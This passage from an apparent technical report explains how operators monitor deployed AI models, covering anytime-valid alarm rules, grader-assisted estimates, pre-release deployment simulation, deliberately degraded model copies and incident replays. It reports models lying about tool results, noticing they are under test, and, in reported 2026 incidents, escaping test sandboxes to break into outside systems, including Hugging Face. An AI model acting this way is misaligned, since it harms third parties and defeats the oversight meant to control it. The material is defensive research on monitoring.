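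Most of that gain comes from separating the borderline group. If the grader gave only a yes or no, dividing the labels optimally between flagged and unflagged conversations would reduce the margin only from ±0.34 to ±0.32. An operator should therefore keep the grader's scores, even if its dashboard shows only flags.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a stratified version of prediction-powered inference that also weights the grader differently in each group. This helps when the grader is reliable on some kinds of conversations and poor on others. The paper's own method goes further by choosing, for each item of production traffic, which graders to run and whether to pay for a human label.

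Stratified sampling is less effective when violations are as rare as the coding agent's, because most of the uncertainty still comes from the turns that look safe. Suppose a month has a million turns, and the company labels 12,000 of the 950,000 with the lowest scores. A single violation among those 12,000 would add 79 to the month's estimated total, or almost 8 per 100,000 turns. The weights keep the estimate right on average, but any one month's estimate depends heavily on whether readers happen to find one violation or none.

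### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An operator will want to repeat this estimate every week or month and raise an alarm when the rate is clearly above the limit. An ordinary confidence interval is designed for a single check. If each weekly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Adding each week's data to the earlier data doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated data streams with a constant rate and calculated a bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it repeatedly as the data accumulated, the share of streams with at least one false alarm soon rose above 10%.

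*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for GLIDE, a Python library for this kind of estimation, simulates an assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, where the limit is 30%. Each week, a model judges 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. The rate never changes, but computing a separate interval each week produces false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. Repeated checking may not be the only cause, because intervals based on 20 labels are rough.

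The operator could demand stronger evidence at each check so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. One standard way to divide the 5% among an unlimited number of checks gives the first check about 3% and each later one much less. At the 52nd check, the operator would raise an alarm only if the data were so unusual that chance would produce them about once in 89,000 tries. This method is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between the data at successive checks.

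Anytime-valid bounds avoid most of this waste. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance, while an anytime-valid 95% bound has at most a 5% chance of *ever* being wrong, however often the operator looks and whenever it stops. This guarantee requires a wider margin at any single check.

Such a guarantee can be understood as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the violation rate is above the limit, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly at the limit. If the rate is at or below the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm only when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when checking after every conversation.

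### An alarm rule with a guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas turned anytime-valid bounds into an alarm rule for deployed models. They call the average loss that a model causes its risk, which could be its error rate or its violation rate. The operator follows these steps:

1. Before launch, it labels a sample and calculates an upper bound, U, on the model's risk at launch. The chance that this bound is too low is at most δ₁.
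2. It chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the largest increase it will accept.
3. After launch, it labels new cases as they arrive and keeps updating L, an anytime-valid lower bound on the running risk, which is the average risk since launch. The chance that L is ever too high is at most δ₂.
4. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the upper bound at launch is 1.5% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, the operator raises an alarm once it is confident that the average since launch is above 2%. The coding company has a fixed limit, so it could skip the first two steps and raise an alarm when L passes 20 per 100,000 turns.

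A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever having one (the type I error) is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds whether or not the traffic changes, and however it changes. The loss must have a fixed minimum and maximum, as a count of violations does. The cases must also be independent, so each of the coding agent's sessions should count as one case.

The rule reacts only to changes that do harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it altered images. Several alterations were obvious to a person, but shifting the digits was the only one that consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points. A monitor that looked for unusual inputs could have raised an alarm for all of them. Avoiding such unnecessary alarms helps an operator whose customers keep finding new but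 harmless uses for a model.

### Adding a grader to the alarm rule

The rule needs a steady supply of true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that need by replacing the labelled average at each step with a prediction-powered estimate. The method adjusts the grader's weight over time using only data from earlier steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ₁ + δ₂, whatever the grader's quality.

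Researchers compared a prediction-powered monitor with a labels-only monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, as it answered general-knowledge, common-sense and medical questions. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that the model couldn't answer, and its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, a delay of about 220 steps, compared with about 250 for the labels-only monitor.

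Better graders helped more. These are the average alarm times with different graders, with a fixed weight of 1 and with the adjusted weight:

| Grader | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best grader, the delay was about a third shorter than with labels alone. With the weakest grader and a fixed weight, the benefit almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding and subtracting a grader's verdicts allows more extreme values at each step, so the bound needs a wider margin, and a weak grader may not reduce the variance enough to offset the wider margin.

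Zhang and colleagues also compared their prediction-powered monitor with one that uses no labels after launch. On an image task where the pictures gradually became noisier, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a labels-only monitor did so at about step 800, and the unlabelled monitor never did. The unlabelled monitor's guarantee also depends on the proxy's false alarms not growing too much after the change, which an operator can't check without labels. For both reasons, even one label per step seems well worth having.

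These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that might make a company withdraw an update. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximation for a constant shift in which the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ₂). Under this approximation, cutting δ₂ from the 20% they used to 5% would make the delay about 1.9 times as long.

Simulations by users of the same method support the main result. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports tests on 250 simulated streams with a 20% allowance for false alarms. The false-alarm rate exceeded that allowance with separate weekly-style intervals but stayed near zero with both anytime-valid monitors. The monitor with a grader detected sudden increases more often and sooner than the one without. The near-zero false-alarm rate also means that the bounds are cautious, and some of that caution delays real alarms.

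### Why a real alarm can come late

All these monitors track the average since they started, so a long safe period can hide a recent decline in safety. If the coding agent takes 12 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns for a year and then jumps to 26, the average since launch won't pass 20 for another 16 months, assuming steady traffic. Labelling every turn perfectly wouldn't shorten that delay. After a jump to 60, the average would take about two and a half months to pass 20.

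The same problem appears in the second scenario of GLIDE's tutorial, where the hallucination rate rises slowly from 28% to 63%. The weekly rate passes the 30% limit in week 18, and the average since launch passes it in week 25. The anytime-valid monitor raises no alarm until week 38, when the assistant is hallucinating in about 55% of conversations. The separate weekly intervals raise an alarm much earlier, but they first do so in week 10, before the rate has started to rise.

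The coding company can limit the delay by restarting its monitor after every update. But if each restart carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over ten updates could reach 40%. Restarting also doesn't help with gradual changes in traffic, which have no obvious starting date. For those, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new monitor at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. The operator is then no longer guaranteed that there will probably never be a false alarm, only that false alarms will be infrequent on average. If each monitor has up to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps.

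Detection takes longer when violations are rare. Suppose the coding agent's rate is already 26 when monitoring starts and the company allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. A labels-only monitor would need about 500,000 labelled turns to establish that the rate is above 20, by Zhang and colleagues' approximation. A grader that caught three quarters of violations with a specificity of 0.9999, and scored 15 extra turns for each labelled one, would reduce that to about 370,000. The published tests all used error rates far higher than this, so their alarm times are a poor guide to how soon a company would detect a rare safety failure.

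The guarantee also covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a real decline, and a monitor with too few labels will hardly ever raise an alarm, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe. The same mathematics can produce an anytime-valid upper bound, which would be more useful for showing safety. A company could require that bound to fall below 20 by a fixed date after each update. Until the bound falls below 20, the company hasn't shown that the update is safe, even if no alarm has gone off.

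### Monitoring one conversation at a time

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies similar guarantees to individual conversations. A second model scores a conversation's safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers use labelled conversations to set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of safe ones ever trigger an alarm. With 199 safe conversations and a 5% limit, their simpler method picks the highest threshold at which no more than nine of the 199 trigger an alarm. Because the method counts whole conversations, the limit already allows for repeated checks within each one.

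This simple threshold did about as well as more complicated sequential tests and generally raised alarms earlier. In the experiment on mathematical reasoning, it flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps on average. But the results depended heavily on the score. With a model trained to detect harmful text word by word, the monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs in one dataset. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of conversations with human attackers. The model's own confidence in its words, which needs no separate grader, was a much weaker signal. With about 30% false alarms allowed, it caught around half of the wrong mathematical solutions, while a dedicated grader caught more than 90%.

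Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can stop a harmful conversation before it finishes, which a monthly estimate can't do. However, its guarantee holds only if new conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An update or a change in traffic can violate that condition, and the monitor can't detect this. An operator can run the monitor on all traffic and keep labelling a random sample of conversations, including those it didn't stop. That sample provides true labels for the running estimate and shows whether the threshold still works.

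## Validating a monitoring design against direct measurement

Before the coding company relies on a monitor, it needs evidence that the monitor's readings lead to the same decisions as a direct test would. It can predict a new version's violation rate and check the prediction after release, which shows how accurate its method is for ordinary updates. It can also deliberately make copies of the model less safe to learn which kinds of safety loss the proxy responds to. Finally, it can run the records of a past incident through the monitor to learn whether the monitor would catch that failure if it happened again, and how quickly.

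### Forecasting a release

To check a proxy by forecasting, an operator writes down the violation rate that the proxy implies for a new version, releases the version and then measures the rate. OpenAI has done this with deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations recorded from an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers followed five steps:

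1. They picked user messages at random from the older model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers fixed a grader prompt for each category of misbehaviour and measured how often the category occurred. These rates were the forecast.
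5. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compared the rates.

The study covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. It excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

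A forecast is more convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. If each model update counts as one piece of evidence, OpenAI has only one blind forecast, no matter how many conversations it used.

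### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, in nine categories over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

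Only five of the 13 cases help distinguish the two methods. In all five, the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong. If the methods were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur about one time in 16. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed any challenging prompt, so that test couldn't indicate a direction. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

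The company with the coding agent also needs to know the size of the rate. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
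| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and would have given OpenAI warning that the rate was about to triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast was also well below GPT-5.2's rate, so it suggested an improvement, but the problem became three times as common.

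A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual rates is about 0.88. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, without the simulation, would have given about 0.87.

OpenAI's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, but the evidence did not support it. The test used a score that measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method had an advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

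That average depends mostly on a few common categories. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts accounts for more than its entire deficit, and its good forecast for lying about tools offsets nearly as much. Leaving out either category would change the result considerably, so 20 categories in one release are too few to show that the simulation is better than a forecast that takes no effort to produce. The test doesn't show that the simulation is useless either.

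The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. An operator also can't know before a release which group a category will fall into.

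The preregistration history shows how much such results can depend on revisions. The comparison with Challenging Prompts gave a p-value of 0.13 for the March forecasts and 0.006 for the April forecasts. The researchers then found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made that correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmation. The only forecasts that OpenAI finalized before the release did not convincingly beat either alternative. Readers can see this only because OpenAI published all three sets of results.

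For the coding company, a forecast with typical errors of this size would sometimes be enough. If the forecast were 3 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns, the true rate would probably be under the limit of 20, although an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would put it at 63. A forecast of 15 would give little indication of whether the true rate was under the limit, because an error of a factor of 1.5 could mean a true rate of 10 or 22, and half of OpenAI's errors were larger than that.

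### Where the errors came from

A simulation can be wrong because its setting differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. OpenAI separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own traffic as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's traffic and the rate in production came from the setting, since the model and the conversations were from the same release. The difference between the simulated rates on GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.2's traffic came from the change in conversations.

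The simulation's unrealistic setting caused most of the largest errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21, if the setting had been perfectly realistic. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the production software, a problem they have since fixed. Errors from the setting can also cancel out other errors, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

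An operator can make the first comparison before it has a new version to forecast. Using only some computing time, the coding company could replay its current agent on its current traffic and see whether the simulated rate matches the 12 per 100,000 that people counted. If the simulated rate is 6 per 100,000, the company knows that something is wrong with the simulation.

A developer could also replay both versions and use the simulation only to estimate the ratio between their rates. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the same calculation gives 81, which is further from the actual 110 than the direct forecast of 92.

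Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, but they complicate any comparison before and after an update. For a typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. The difference between models was larger only for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also edited system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so traffic wasn't the only cause of the variation. Still, if the coding company compared the week before an update with the week after, it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. OpenAI's analysis suggests that replaying only the most recent conversations would reduce the error from changing traffic.

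New uses are harder to anticipate, because old sessions contain no requests for a tool the agent didn't yet have. The method also works only for violations common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### When the forecast and the outcome share a grader

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the simulated replies and the real ones. Using the same grader makes the two rates comparable, but comparing them won't reveal mistakes that the grader makes on both sides. Suppose the coding agent's next version will take 24 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns, and the grader catches half of them. The company forecasts 12, releases the version and measures 12. The forecast matches the measurement even though the agent's true rate is over its limit.

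The comparison therefore validates the simulation as a substitute for graded traffic. It does not test whether the grades are accurate, for which OpenAI relied on earlier checks of its graders. The risk of grader error is greatest for the deception categories, because their graders read the model's private reasoning. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the graders may miss more violations in both the simulation and production, and both measured rates will then fall together.

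To rule this out, people need to label a random sample of replies from each side without knowing which side a reply came from. The company can then correct each side's rate using the labels from that side, as it would when comparing two versions.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour depends on a similar assumption, that it finds anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. OpenAI reported that, if this holds, GPT-5.4's traffic contained no new kind of misalignment more common than about 3 per 100,000. The main evidence for the assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The researchers call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

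### Whether the model can tell it is in a simulation

A forecast would also be misleading if the model behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional evaluations as either real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations.

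GPT-5.2's reasoning followed the same pattern. It referred to grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of one group of alignment evaluations and 76% of another. Since Hsu and Arnesen found large gaps between a test and production, the similarity between real and simulated conversations is an advantage of replaying conversations. It doesn't prove that the model behaves identically in both. Much of the difference between the simulated conversations and traditional tests also came from obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions.

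Agents are more likely to notice that they are being tested, because the tester has to simulate their tools' responses. A session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

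The researchers then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated violation rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to its real ones. These results are encouraging for the coding company, but the researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might find differences that this one missed. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation and that operators need to keep checking simulated results against live use.

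A rougher simulation can still be worth running before that check. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated customers and made-up responses from the tools that would change records. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have found failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to screen out bad versions and relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy, so the simulation has to reveal serious faults but doesn't have to predict a rate. The bank has to keep updating the simulated tools and customers as the real ones change.

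### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't replay a company's private conversations. OpenAI tested a substitute by having three of its models continue 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate in a category were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

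Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. For the categories involving misalignment, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. An auditor could use this method to notice that a behaviour is ten times as common in one company's model as in another's, but not to tell whether a model is above or below a limit close to its true rate. WildChat contains people's chats with OpenAI's models, not agents' work, so OpenAI's result may not apply to coding agents or to other companies' models.

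### Making a model less safe on purpose

Forecasts test a proxy only on the updates that occur. If the next five updates are all harmless, the company learns only how the proxy behaves when nothing goes wrong. To learn how it behaves when safety declines, the company can deliberately cause a decline.

The experiment uses several copies of the model in a closed setting, with simulated tools and no customers. Engineers make each copy slightly less safe than the one before, for example by fine-tuning them on 100, 300 and 1,000 examples of unauthorised actions. If a vendor controls the weights, the company can instead remove instructions about permissions one at a time, or give the agent longer and longer tasks. The company then runs a direct test and the proxy on every copy and plots one result against the other.

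Suppose the company does this for two causes of wear, and gets these rates per 100,000 turns:

| Unauthorised actions | Alerts, if the cause is careless edits | Alerts, if the cause is borrowed credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 30 | 22 | 10 |
| 40 | 30 | 11 |

For careless edits, the points lie on a steep line, so an alarm set slightly below 15 alerts would go off before the agent reached its limit. The line for borrowed credentials is almost flat, and the same alarm would not go off even at 40 violations. Setting the alarm at 10 would hardly help, because harmless changes in traffic could easily raise alerts by a tenth. The company needs a different proxy for credentials, or more frequent direct tests of how the agent uses them.

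Reading 100,000 turns for every copy would take far too long, so the company can instead use tasks that provoke more violations. If the launch version fails 3% of them, 1,000 tasks will produce about 30 failures, and a copy that fails 50 of the same tasks will clearly stand out. A curve based on these tasks may not hold for ordinary work, so the company should also check one or two copies on replayed customer sessions.

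A company that deliberately makes an agent less safe should also first verify that the test setting is actually isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

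#### Holding back whole causes of wear

Engineers who know how they will damage the model can build a monitor that detects exactly that damage. To estimate the monitor's coverage fairly, they need to hold back entire causes of damage, such as careless edits, until the monitor is finished. Holding back only some examples of careless edits isn't enough if they used others to build the monitor.

Suppose the company lists 12 causes, uses four to develop its monitor and has a separate team stage the other eight. If the monitor raises an alarm before the limit in six of the eight, its estimated coverage is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 97%. The company can narrow that interval by staging more causes, but not by running more sessions per cause. The estimate also treats all causes as equally likely. If most real updates expand the agent's access to accounts, missing the credential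 problem matters more than its one-eighth weight in the estimate suggests.

Some of the causes should be ones the monitor's builders are unlikely to think of. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, covers a 2025 finding that a model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up traits such as misalignment, even when that output is only sequences of numbers. This happens only when both models started from the same initial weights. A team that screened its fine-tuning data for harmful text would see nothing wrong with such data, so it is a good case to hold back.

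#### Signals measured during training

Developers already collect some of the data for such curves. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment at successive steps of reinforcement learning and uses the results to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. Its December post gives no figures. Because the flags come from the monitors themselves, they can supply only the proxy values, not the direct measurements.

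OpenAI's earlier results for o3 come closer because they include both a proxy and a direct measurement. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, its reasoning about oversight and its misaligned actions both fell sharply before release. But two data points can't show whether monitoring the reasoning would have given warning of a rise in misaligned actions. Duan's experiment with updated models measured how much the probes deteriorated after fine-tuning, but not whether the models' behaviour also got worse.

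Persona vectors, directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as dishonesty, are another possible proxy. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes them as reliable for detecting when a model expresses a trait. An operator would still have to check whether their readings rise with the violation rate as a model deteriorates, and whether they rise before that rate reaches the limit.

The experiment should also include copies whose behaviour stays the same while their writing changes. In another result in the digest, researchers trained models to admit in their reasoning when they were exploiting flaws in how a task was scored, and the share of this behaviour that went undetected fell from 88% to 6%. Training alone can evidently change a monitor's sensitivity a great deal, and a plot in which only the model's safety varies won't show how much.

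### Replaying a past incident

After an incident, the company can run the records through its current monitor to measure how soon an alarm would have gone off. Real incidents contain details that engineers might never have thought to include in a staged test.

OpenAI used an incident from July 2026 to validate a monitoring design. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first escape attempts to July 9 and the breach of Hugging Face to July 11–13. On the weekend of July 18, more than a week after the first attempts, OpenAI's staff found evidence that their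 own models were responsible.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes an alert that early would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

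#### Why hindsight flatters a replay

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this incident, so its engineers knew what they needed to catch. Even if nobody tuned the monitors to the recording, the incident would have influenced which behaviours the monitors looked for and which systems they covered. A monitor built after a failure may detect that failure but do much worse on the next one.

The comparison between a week and 30 minutes also combines the effect of turning monitors on with the effect of updating them. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluation where the incident began. Switching on the old monitors might have produced much of the improvement. OpenAI could test this by replaying the same records through the July version.

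A replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to the monitoring. If staff had interrupted the agents after 30 minutes, the agents might have tried something else, and agents that knew about the new monitors might have acted differently from the start. Replaying one incident doesn't measure the false alarm rate either. A monitor that flagged every session would have raised the alarm even sooner, so the company needs to replay ordinary days too and count the alerts.

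An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Staffing can also cause delays. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI lets only alerts from frontier training wake someone at any hour and limits alerts from most other work to office hours. An alert that takes 30 minutes to appear could then wait all night. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

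A live case from September is better evidence on this point because the monitors faced a new event and OpenAI also measured the human response. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet through a misconfigured address-lookup service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is a single success, and a list of detected incidents can't show how many went undetected.

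#### Using known incidents to measure what a search misses

Anthropic was able to check its own search against an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three break-ins. In August, staff preparing material for an outside evaluator found a fourth break-in in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

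Finding four out of four is reassuring, but with so few cases it shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. That figure assumes the four were independent and typical, though all four came from tests built by the same partner. Replaying the three known incidents could not have revealed why the first search missed the fourth, which was in transcripts that search never examined. An operator should therefore check which sessions reach the monitor, as well as how many violations it catches among them.

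#### Making a replay harder to pass

The coding company can reduce the benefit of hindsight by splitting its incidents by date. With ten incidents, its engineers might develop the monitor on the first six, test it on the last four, and make no changes after seeing the results. They can also alter details of an incident, such as the file names or the order of the agent's actions, to check that the monitor isn't relying on them. Each new incident is then a new test of the version that was running before it happened.

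Because real incidents are so rare, most operators will add simulated ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks alongside recorded incidents among its tests. Simulated failures can be easier to catch than real ones, so a detection rate based on them is probably too high. Tuning can also distort comparisons between monitors. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI published no detection rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the advantage was.

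### What a validation report should state

Someone who has to decide whether to trust a monitoring design needs to find at least the following in the report on its validation:

- The safety property and its limit, the traffic that the test covered and left out, and the exact versions of the model, proxy and grader.
- Who or what judged the violations, how often those judgements were wrong, and whether the same grader produced both the prediction and the outcome.
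- When the team fixed its predictions and alarm thresholds, and every later change, with the results before and after it.
- How the proxy compared with a free alternative, such as assuming that nothing has changed.
- The number of separate updates, causes of wear and incidents behind each result, in addition to the number of conversations.
- Which causes of wear the team held back while building the monitor, and which of them the monitor missed.
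- The share of violations caught and the number of false alarms at the threshold in actual use.
- The time from a violation to the alert, and from the alert to a person or system stopping the activity.
- The largest errors and their likely causes, even if the average error was small.

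## How often to test directly, and what to do when the readings disagree

The company learns from validation roughly which failures its proxy can detect. It needs direct tests to find the rest, and it has to decide how often to run them. Engineers who maintain emergency valves in industrial plants face a similar choice and have a simple formula for it.

### Partial and full tests of a safety valve

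An emergency shutdown valve may stay open for months or years, but it has to close when something goes wrong. If it gets stuck, nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Closing it completely is a good test but often means shutting down the plant, which is expensive and carries its own risks.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, describe a compromise called partial-stroke testing. Operators partly close a valve, for example by 15% of its travel, and then reopen it. This reveals a stuck valve, but not one that would stop halfway or leak once closed. To find those faults, operators run a full proof test less often.

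IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems of this kind. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, requires operators to base the interval between proof tests on a calculation of how likely the system is to fail. So an operator can choose an acceptable probability of failure and work out the schedule from it.

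For a deployed model, the proxy measure corresponds to the partial test, and the direct test corresponds to the full test. A failure means that a safety property has exceeded its limit, for example, when the coding agent takes more than 20 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns.

### Calculating the time spent in undetected failure

Let the failure rate λ be the average number of failures per month. If the company tests every T months and a failure is equally likely to begin at any time, the failure goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average. The share of time the agent spends in undetected failure is therefore λ × T/2.

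With a proxy, some failures come to light sooner. Let C be the proxy's coverage, Tp the interval between proxy readings and Td the interval between direct tests. A share C of failures lasts Tp/2 on average before the proxy detects it, and the rest last Td/2:

share of time in undetected failure ≈ C·λ·Tp/2 + (1 − C)·λ·Td/2

Suppose λ is 0.02 a month, or about one failure every four years:

| Proxy | Direct test | Share of time in undetected failure |
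|---|---|---|
| None | Every 6 months | 6.0% |
| Weekly, 70% coverage | Every 6 months | 2.0% |
| Daily, 70% coverage | Every 6 months | 1.8% |
| Weekly, 70% coverage | Every 3 months | 1.1% |

Adding the weekly proxy helps a great deal, but running it daily adds almost nothing because more frequent readings don't reduce the failures it can't detect. With the weekly proxy and a direct test every six months, those failures account for 1.8 of the 2.0 percentage points. Raising the proxy's coverage from 70% to 85% would help about as much as doubling the number of direct tests.

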